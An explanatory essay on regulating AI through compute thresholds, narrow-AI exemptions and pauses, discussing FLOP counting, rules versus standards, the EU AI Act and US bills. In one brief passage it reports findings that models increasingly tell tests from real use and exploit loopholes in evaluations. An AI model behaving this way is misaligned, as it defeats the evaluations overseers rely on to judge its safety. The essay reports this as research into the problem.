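# Can a line be drawn between safe and unsafe AI? Compute limits, narrow-AI exemptions, pauses and the alternatives

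## What a line between safe and unsafe AI has to do

Anyone who proposes to restrict dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) has to specify which systems the restriction covers. The usual proposals are a limit on the computation used to build a system, an exemption for systems that do only one narrow job, and a pause on the most advanced systems. Each draws a line between systems that face a duty, a delay or a ban and systems that do not.

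The line is hard to draw because a restriction has to apply before a system does harm, when nobody can observe the danger directly. A company that wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon can't wait for someone to try. It can run tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An outside regulator is unlikely to settle the question if a model's own developers cannot.

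So a rule uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger, such as the computation used to train the model or its score on a test. Any proxy leads to false alarms, where the rule restricts a harmless system, and misses, where it leaves a dangerous one unrestricted.

### How developers build AI systems, and what people call them

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. During training, the program works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the output is wrong.

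Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns a broad range of patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data. Post-training covers all later training, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Each use of the finished model is called inference. A developer usually combines the model with other software before selling it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters.

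All of this takes arithmetic, which engineers count in single steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce a model's weights, and inference compute is the arithmetic used each time someone runs the finished model. The distinction matters for drawing a line because a model can gain ability at any stage. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data, but that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute. Two systems with identical pre-training can therefore have very different abilities.

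Other terms describe how broad a system's abilities are. Narrow AI is competent in one limited domain or task, such as playing chess or ranking search results. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at about human level across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at essentially all of them.

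None of these terms has a settled definition. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the legal research institute LawAI, collects 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI and notes that writers use "AGI", "strong AI" and "human-level AI" both inconsistently and interchangeably. Even "AI" is hard to define. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes the field as building agents that do the right thing. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that this description arguably includes a toaster, which does the right thing when it toasts bread properly.

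### Four ways a boundary can be rough

Some boundaries are rough because the concept has borderline cases, meaning cases that a definition does not clearly include or exclude even when everyone knows all the facts. AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is a good example. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as AI designed for one specific task "or a few very similar tasks", and they count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt models of this type to predict how proteins interact, to find where small molecules bind and to design new peptides. Someone else could look at the same list and see a few very similar tasks. More information about AlphaFold 3 would not settle this, since the two sides already agree on what it does. (The ancient sorites puzzle, about how many grains make a heap, concerns concepts of this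 sort.)

An exact number removes that doubt. If a rule covers every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, and there is an agreed way of counting, it is clear whether the rule covers a given model, even one close to the limit. But compute is only a proxy for danger. A giant translation model may be harmless while a much smaller model that designs viruses is not. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991) makes the same point about the minimum driving age. "Sixteen" is precise, but its supporters know that some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and that some adults don't.

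The link between proxy and danger can also change over time, even if no one cheats. LawAI calls one result "governance misspecification", in which a legal term that was a reasonable proxy when lawmakers chose it becomes a worse match for their goal as the technology changes. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", starting at a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. A compute limit for AI faces a similar problem if better training methods produce the same ability with less computation each year, except that its threshold would have to be lowered rather than raised.

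Sometimes people do try to get round the measure. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart noticed in monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a target for control, an effect now known as Goodhart's law. LawAI gives a legal example, the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a weapon that would travel through space on an orbital path but come down before completing a full circuit, so it was not, strictly speaking, in orbit.

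An AI developer can adapt to a compute limit in similar ways. It can stop a training run just under the limit and use the saved computation for inference. It can also use distillation, training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" so that the small model gains much of the ability with far less computation. Tests have the same problem, except that the model being tested may also adapt. Bengio and colleagues find that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

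Borderline cases, poor proxies, drift and adaptation are separate problems that need different fixes. A more careful definition helps with borderline cases but not with drift. Regular updates help with drift, but they don't make compute a good proxy for danger, since a harmless translation model can still exceed an updated compute limit. A proxy that works well in historical data may also stop working once a rule adopts it, because developers then have a reason to adapt to it. Finding one dangerous system below a compute limit shows that the limit is imperfect, but isn't enough to determine which of these problems needs fixing.

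### Ten imagined systems

A small example shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose a law restricts every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. The table lists ten invented systems from most to least compute, along with whether each is assumed to be dangerous.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous? | Restricted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that can break into networks unaided | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Correct |
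| Translation model for 200 languages | 4 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | False alarm |
| Chat model that can coach a novice through weapons work | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Weather forecasting model | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | False alarm |
| Older chat model | 8 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Correct |
| Model that designs viruses | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | Miss |
| Medical image reader | 6 × 10²³ | No | No | Correct |
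| Small model distilled from the coding agent | 5 × 10²³ | Yes | No | Miss |
| Chess program | 10²² | No | No | Correct |
| Spam filter | 10¹⁸ | No | No | Correct |

The law gets six of the ten right. It catches two of the four dangerous systems, and half of what it catches is harmless.

Changing the compute limit changes the mix of errors. At 3 × 10²⁵, the law produces only one false alarm but misses the weapons coach, which brings the misses to three. At 10²⁴, it catches the virus designer but also restricts the older chat model, a third false alarm. To avoid all misses, lawmakers have to set the limit below 5 × 10²³, where the law also restricts four of the six harmless systems, all except the chess program and the spam filter. No limit sorts all ten systems correctly, because the harmless translation model used more compute than three of the four dangerous systems. Which mix is best depends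 on how bad each error is, which the table doesn't show.

No real regulator has the table's "Dangerous?" column, whose entries are made up for the example. In practice, people learn about false alarms and misses late, if at all, and they may never discover a false alarm when a rule stops a harmless product from being made.

Problems with a system that a line would miss do sometimes come to light. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes a case from the United Kingdom. When the pandemic cancelled school exams in 2020, regulators used an algorithm to work out pupils' grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. The algorithm raised the same concerns about bias as complex AI, but it relied on decades-old statistical methods, so a law that covered only modern deep-learning systems would have missed it. Students and parents protested, and senior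 civil servants resigned.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can regulate driving with a number, such as a speed limit, or without one, by requiring reasonable care. Legal theorists call the speed limit a rule and the duty of care a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. This distinction is separate from how simple the law is, since a rule can be one number or ten pages of numbers and exceptions.

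Somebody has to work out what safe driving is in either case, and the choice between a rule and a standard determines who does it. With a speed limit, the legislature studies the road once and drivers only have to read the sign. With reasonable care, every driver has to judge the road, and after an accident a court has to judge it again. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to follow and enforce. A rule works better when a great many people face much the same situation, and a standard works better when situations are rare and unlike each other, since lawmakers would otherwise spend their effort on cases that never come up.

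For advanced AI, some of these considerations favour a standard and others count against it. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and each new model differs from the last, which favours a standard such as "take reasonable care that your model does not enable mass casualties". But a court applies a standard after the fact, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic. It may also be too late for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall them. A standard also leaves the first judgement to the developer, who knows the most about the model but, as Bengio and colleagues observe, is under competitive pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk.

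Schauer treats rules and case-by-case judgement as points along a continuum, and some arrangements fall between them. For example, an official could apply a standard to each model before release, as a licensing authority does. The decision then comes before the harm, but the regulator does most of the work of deciding and needs evidence that is hard to get from pre-release tests.

For Schauer, a rule is something that binds even where it fits its purpose badly. A police officer enforcing a limit of 55 miles per hour decides how fast the car was going, not whether 60 was safe on an empty road that morning. If she could decide that too, the limit would be a rule of thumb. Similarly, if officials may set aside a compute limit whenever they think a model is harmless, they have to judge danger directly, which the limit was supposed to spare them from doing.

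A rule can cover cases it shouldn't and miss cases it should cover. A "No dogs allowed" sign keeps a well-behaved guide dog out of a restaurant but, read literally, allows a bear. Schauer notes that admitting the guide dog seems to take less official authority than stretching the sign to cover the bear, though he adds that this depends on which misuse of official power one thinks is worse. If he's right, officials can correct false alarms case by case, with waivers, more easily than they can correct misses. Waiving a compute limit for a weather model would take little authority, whereas applying it to a virus-designing model that falls below the limit would mean enforcing a law that nobody passed.

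A rule that fits some cases badly is not necessarily a bad rule. Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, discusses a minimum drinking age of 21, which does nothing about people over 21 who cannot drink responsibly. In Schauer's view, this mismatch is not in itself a defect. It raises the question of whether to keep or revise the rule, which depends on what would replace it. People arguing about AI limits often skip this comparison and treat a single counterexample as a refutation.

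### Why a reporting duty can use a looser definition than a ban

How exact a legal definition must be depends on what the law does to those it covers. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, cited by LawAI, says a good definition is neither too broad nor too narrow, and is precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others add that a developer should be able to tell in advance whether a planned model will be covered. These aims compete, and the consequences of the law help decide which should give way.

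If the law in the table only required developers to tell a regulator about their models, a limit below 5 × 10²³ FLOP would make four developers of harmless systems fill in an unnecessary form, and the regulator would hear about all four dangerous systems. A developer unsure whether the law applied could file anyway. If the law instead made it a crime to build the models it covers, the four harmless systems would never exist, and an unsure developer would have to risk prison or give up the project. Courts in the United States also tolerate less vagueness in criminal laws than in other laws, and can strike down a criminal statute so vague that ordinary people have to guess what it forbids.

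O'Shaughnessy goes further and argues that policymakers can sometimes do without a definition where precision is not essential. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, did this in an influential document that focuses on the effects of AI systems. He also describes how a legislature can adopt a broad definition while a specialised agency writes precise ones for particular problems, which it can revise faster than the legislature can amend a statute.

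A loose definition can cause problems even when no one faces a penalty. In 2017 the New York City Council created a task force to examine the city's use of "automated decision systems". According to O'Shaughnessy, one city agency objected that the working definition was so broad it might include formulas in spreadsheets, and the members could not agree on a better one. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems the city should oversee.

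## Limits on training compute

Lawmakers who want to single out the most advanced AI models have usually done so by training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Whether a model exceeds that threshold depends on which computation is counted.

### How to count training compute

A developer can estimate the figure before training starts from two quantities. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, most of which are weights. The other is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. In the kind of neural network behind chatbots, processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

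training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just under the EU limit. With the same text, a developer would reach the limit at about 111 billion parameters. A 405-billion-parameter model would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵. That is close to the Austrian regulator's estimate for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives as about 3.8 × 10²⁵. (Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for those the formula should include only the parameters in use.)

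The other way to calculate the figure is from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips for ten weeks. The estimate has to allow for chips running well below full speed in real training runs.

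People disagree about which computation should count toward a model's training total. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU AI Act includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, and that fine-tuning adds little to the total. They also point out that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would require a new measurement, and perhaps a new report, for every version.

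In their 2024 figures, fine-tuning used about 1% of pre-training compute in most cases and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model at about 200%. At 14%, the 70-billion-parameter model above would reach 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the EU limit, but at 59% it would cross that limit. The choice mattered little when post-training used a negligible amount of compute, but it matters more as developers put more of their effort into post-training.

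Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Writing takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so a 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. Counting that compute would add about 13% to the training total of the smaller model that learns from the text.

Compute limits are harder to apply to reused models. Suppose a company takes a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and spends another 2 × 10²⁴ on it. The new model is far below the EU limit if only the company's own training counts, but far above it if the original training counts too. California's legislature tried a compromise in a 2024 bill, SB 1047. The bill treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, according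 to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there was no standard way to count training compute when they wrote, but they don't think the details of the method are critical, because the compute used for pre-training was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a reporting duty, but the method matters more to a developer who faces a heavy fine and whose total could be 9 × 10²⁴ or 1.1 × 10²⁵ depending on how it is counted.

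### What the law does above the limit

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not pose risks of large-scale harm.

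The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the limit, according to its guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025). This addresses Schauer's worry about the guide dog and the bear, that officials can waive a rule more easily than they can stretch it, because the legislature has given them written authority to do both. They still need evidence about each model, and the Act suggests considering factors such as its number of users, training data and tested abilities. Below the limit, then, the Commission must still judge danger case by case.

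President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute limit in force anywhere. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. A lower limit applied to models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

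In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill with the same compute threshold but much heavier consequences. AGORA's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers who train a system with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request. It would ban the release of covered systems that don't comply, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal.

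| Measure | Limit | Effect above the limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can rebut; notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | In force; duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
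| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute | Model counted as a "covered model" | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ operations | Compulsory federal testing; no release without taking part | Proposed; not enacted as of February 2026 |

The dates for the AI Act come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its duties, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Newer laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and South Korea (the AI Basic Act) also use limits of 10²⁶.

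SB 1047's second condition, a training cost above $100 million, would have exempted larger models each year as compute got cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, using an optimistic price for renting chips. At that price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cost condition was already harder to meet than the 10²⁶ threshold.

### How many models the limits catch

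When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially reported training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates put several others over that limit, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. No model had an officially reported figure above 10²⁶ FLOP.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶ by April 2025. Extrapolating to the end of 2028, the paper gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶. The 90% confidence intervals are wide (103 to 306 and 45 to 148, respectively), but even their low ends are several times the 2025 counts. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more models were likely to pass the EU limit within months.

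The limit in the EU's Act is meant to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and 165 models cannot all meet that description. If the limit stays where it is, most developers of models above it will have to take on the extra duties or persuade the Commission, case by case, that their models are harmless.

### The case for compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before there is a model for regulators to test. A company planning a training run that costs millions of dollars has to reserve chips and set a budget, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. Heim and Koessler regard this as a major advantage of compute over other measures. If a planned run will exceed the limit, the developer can take precautions before it starts, such as stronger security against theft of the weights.

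Outsiders can also, in principle, check how much compute a developer uses. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can report this without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Nobody does this yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that regulation in the EU, the US and the UK has relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

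Some tools for checking already exist. Cloud companies keep detailed billing records, but these cover only their own customers, not developers' private data centres. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but they haven't systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their training. Chips that securely count their own operations would provide better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

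The most important claim behind compute limits, and the one critics dispute most, is that models trained with more compute are more dangerous. The evidence comes from scaling laws, regularities that researchers have observed across many training runs. As training compute increases, a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, falls fairly predictably. Lower loss usually comes with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm when someone misuses them, and people rely on them more, so their failures matter more.

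Each link in this chain is imperfect. Performance on a task can jump suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse. Harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Suppose, hypothetically, that the correlations between compute and loss, loss and ability, and ability and danger were each 0.8. In a simple linear model where each depends only on the one before, the correlation between compute and danger would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Heim and Koessler likewise call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

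They still prefer a compute limit to the alternatives as a starting point. Reducing a model's training compute, with the same design and algorithms, generally makes it less capable, whereas a developer can lower its score on a particular test without making it much less capable. Because compute costs money, a high limit also doesn't affect small companies and universities. They estimated in 2024 that training a model at the EU limit cost about $7 million, excluding staff and experiments.

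Regulators elsewhere use crude thresholds in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. Platforms that large are worth a closer look, even though reaching 45 million users doesn't in itself make a platform harmful.

### What the critics say

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues against compute thresholds. Cohere sells language models to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how regulators treat them. The paper draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who headed the company's research lab. It accepts that thresholds work well in fields such as medicine because the link between the measurement and the harm is direct and well documented, as with the cut-off doctors use for low birth weight. It argues that no such evidence connects training compute to danger.

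Training compute is an incomplete measure of a model's risk. Developers can also improve a model by cleaning the training data, fine-tuning the model better or changing its architecture. The harm a model does depends on the data it learned from, the safety training it received and the setting in which people use it, none of which a compute total measures.

Cohere also points to small models that beat larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These examples compare parameters, whereas the legal limits are set in operations, and training a small model on enough text can take a lot of compute. By the formula above, training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as training 180 billion parameters on about 670 billion tokens. The smaller models in Cohere's examples are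 also newer, so the examples are better evidence that training methods improve with time than that compute makes no difference among models of the same generation.

That improvement is central to Dean Ball's argument in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. Ball, who writes about AI policy, compares compute limits with American banking law, which sets different rules for banks depending on how much capital they hold. Those rules distort behaviour, but banks generally still want to grow. AI companies, however, already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a limit gives them another reason to do so. Ball notes that within about a year of GPT-4's release, Cohere had an open model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

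Ball thinks this leaves regulators with two bad options. If they keep raising the limit to follow the most advanced models, it will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave the limit alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry, at great cost and with little evidence of harm.

The first half of this depends on trusting large companies to keep testing without a legal duty. Competition gives them a reason to skimp on testing, which is when a duty would matter most. Ball does accept that the government could require reports from developers at the highest levels of compute, so the disagreement with Heim and Koessler is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Both sides would let a large training run trigger a report, but only Heim and Koessler would also let it trigger testing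 and temporary precautions.

### How a fixed number drifts

Researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, which means they can train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C FLOP today will take C ÷ rᵗ after t years. With r = 3, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, in three years.

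The answer depends heavily on r, as this table of assumed rates shows for an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²² |

Nobody has established the real rate of progress. Researchers have to choose which performance to hold constant and when in a model's development to measure it, and Heim and Koessler found no agreement on either. Measuring loss right after pre-training can give a very different rate from measuring how well the finished product writes code, even for the same models. Studies that Heim and Koessler cite find that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Including those gains makes progress look much faster.

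Falling prices add to the effect. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If efficiency also tripled each year, the cost of a given ability would fall from $7 million to just under $100,000 in three years. By then, a limit that once applied to a few rich companies would miss many people who could afford the same ability.

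Whether regulators should lower or raise the limit over time depends on what they want it to cover. To keep covering the same level of ability as methods improve, they have to divide the limit by 3 each year (if that is the right rate). But the largest training runs grow about fourfold each year in Heim and Koessler's data, so regulators who want to keep covering only the largest models have to multiply the limit by 4. Starting from 10²⁵, the two limits would be 3.7 × 10²³ and 6.4 × 10²⁶ after three years, more than 1,700 times apart.

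So calls to "update the threshold" can mean lowering it or raising it, depending on what the limit is for. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, the limit has to come down. If the worry is that nobody yet understands the newest models, the limit can go up, because officials learn more each year about the older ones. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act in this second way, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The experts whose advice Ansari describes likewise recommend that the EU raise its limit to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

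Heim and Koessler also argue that even a limit tied to a fixed ability may not have to fall as fast as efficiency improves, because society can adapt. For example, software companies can use AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers find them. An ability that was once dangerous may then do less damage a few years later. It could also do more damage if attackers become more numerous or better organised.

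One proposal avoids choosing a new number by adjusting the measure of compute for progress in training methods. "Effective compute" is the amount of compute a model would have needed to reach its performance with older methods. If methods have become three times as efficient, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler think companies can use this measure internally but advise regulators against it for now. It lacks most of the advantages of raw compute, since nobody can calculate it reliably until after training, there is no standard way to do so, and publishing it could reveal how far a company's methods have advanced.

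### Reinforcement learning and inference

Compute is a better proxy when most of a model's ability comes from pre-training, so the recent shift towards post-training and inference weakens it.

Reinforcement learning complicates a compute limit whether or not regulators count it. If they count only pre-training, they leave out a growing part of what makes a model capable. Counting all training compute gives a complete total, but one that is harder to interpret, because an operation used for reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce the same ability as one used for pre-training. Two models could each be trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, one with a tenth of it in reinforcement learning and the other with half, and have very different abilities. The scaling laws that justify the limit come from pre-training, so they can't be used to tell which model is more capable.

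The simple formula also stops working for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and then learns from how well they did. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, while learning from one takes about six. To estimate the total, a developer needs separate counts of the tokens written and the tokens learned from, or else chip records.

Limits on training compute do not count inference, which is the running of a finished model. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training. A model's inference compute therefore equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which is 45 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter model. Using that much compute on a single hard problem can make a large difference to the result, but spreading it over millions of short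 conversations does not make the model more capable in any one of them.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews the EU, US and UK measures and finds that none imposes a duty tied to inference. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a system that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how poorly the training compute counted by law could reflect a system's abilities.

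A second limit, on inference, wouldn't easily fix this. A limit on a model's total inference compute would mostly depend on its popularity, so a homework helper with a hundred million users would reach it before a hacking tool with ten users. A limit on the compute used for each task would track danger more closely, but someone would have to monitor how individual customers use the model. Ansari notes that cloud companies would have to monitor huge numbers of small requests, many of them automated, whereas training involves only a few large customers. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than recording the size of a training run does.

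Heim and Koessler considered part of this problem in 2024. They expected improvements after pre-training to be too small to let a model catch up with one pre-trained on orders of magnitude more compute, and they noted that some of these improvements work better on larger models. That may still be right, but if extra inference helps every model, those below the limit can become dangerous even while the ones with the most training compute remain the most capable. A compute limit would then still cover the most capable models, but the number of dangerous models it misses would grow each year.

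### Revising the limit and using it as a first screen

Defenders of compute limits concede most of these problems but say that no one should treat the number as permanent or final. Pistillo and colleagues, for instance, describe a compute limit as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and they say there must be a mechanism for updating it.

The measures in the table differ in how easy they are to update. Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to revise its limits regularly. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be much harder to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new one, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution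 approving it. The bill's testing programme would run for seven years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would take about 4.6 × 10²² by the end.

Officials who have the power to revise a compute threshold may not use it in time. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that the Commission planned to review its threshold that year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. The threshold dates from 2023, and enforcement was about to begin. Bertuzzi also notes that any revision creates a difficulty because companies want to know well in advance which rules will apply to them.

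A limit could instead rise with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* looks at a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Its median forecast is that this rule would catch a steady 14 to 16 models over the coming years, while the fixed limits would catch more and more. That would keep a regulator's workload manageable. But a developer couldn't be sure whether a planned model would be covered without knowing what its competitors were training, and companies often keep that secret.

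A moving limit also does not correspond to a fixed level of danger. Suppose the largest run today uses 10²⁶ FLOP and the limit is a tenth of that, 10²⁵. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the limit will be 6.4 × 10²⁶ in three years. If training also becomes three times as efficient each year, a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP then would be as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ today. That model would be more capable than any that exists now, but the rule would not cover it.

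The defenders also answer that the consequences of crossing a compute threshold should depend on how well compute measures danger. Heim and Koessler propose that a crude proxy should trigger only light, reversible duties, such as notifying the government, testing the model and taking temporary precautions. Any further duties would depend on the test results, and the developer could drop the precautions if the model turned out to be harmless. They would base heavier duties on compute alone only if the threshold were so high that it affected just a few rich companies. On this view, the evidence that compute is a poor measure of danger is a strong objection to an outright cap, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed, but a much weaker objection to a duty to report.

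This approach handles false alarms well, because a developer whose model is wrongly flagged faces only some forms and tests. It helps less with misses, because the rule never requires tests for a model below the limit. Better algorithms and heavier use of inference both increase the number of dangerous systems below the limit. Keeping an old limit in place does too, if the aim is to cover a fixed level of ability.

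To catch risky systems that fall below a compute limit, regulators can lower the limit and accept more false alarms, or find those systems another way, as the Commission can by designating models. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute, such as specialised biological tools, could be very risky, and they leave part of that problem to other regulation. These tools typically take about a hundredth of the compute needed to train general-purpose models, so a general limit low enough to include them would also cover many other developers.

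## Exemptions for narrow AI

A common way to reduce the false alarms from a low compute limit is to exempt narrow AI. Lawmakers could then tightly restrict general-purpose models while hospitals kept using image readers and forecasters kept improving weather models. But the exemption adds misses if a dangerous system qualifies as narrow, so the legal definition of "narrow" matters a great deal.

### An exemption for biology

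In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He believes superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and he wanted no exceptions for governments or armies. The one exception he considered was for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on internet text and would have to stop before it reached "the level where they start talking or planning".

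The exemption has three tests: the developer's purpose must be biology, the training data must not include internet text, and the finished model must not be able to talk or plan. A regulator can apply the purpose test before training, but mostly has to take the developer's word for it. Inspectors can also check the data before training if they have access to it. The ability test has to wait until there is a model to test. MIRI's own draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), concedes that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it.

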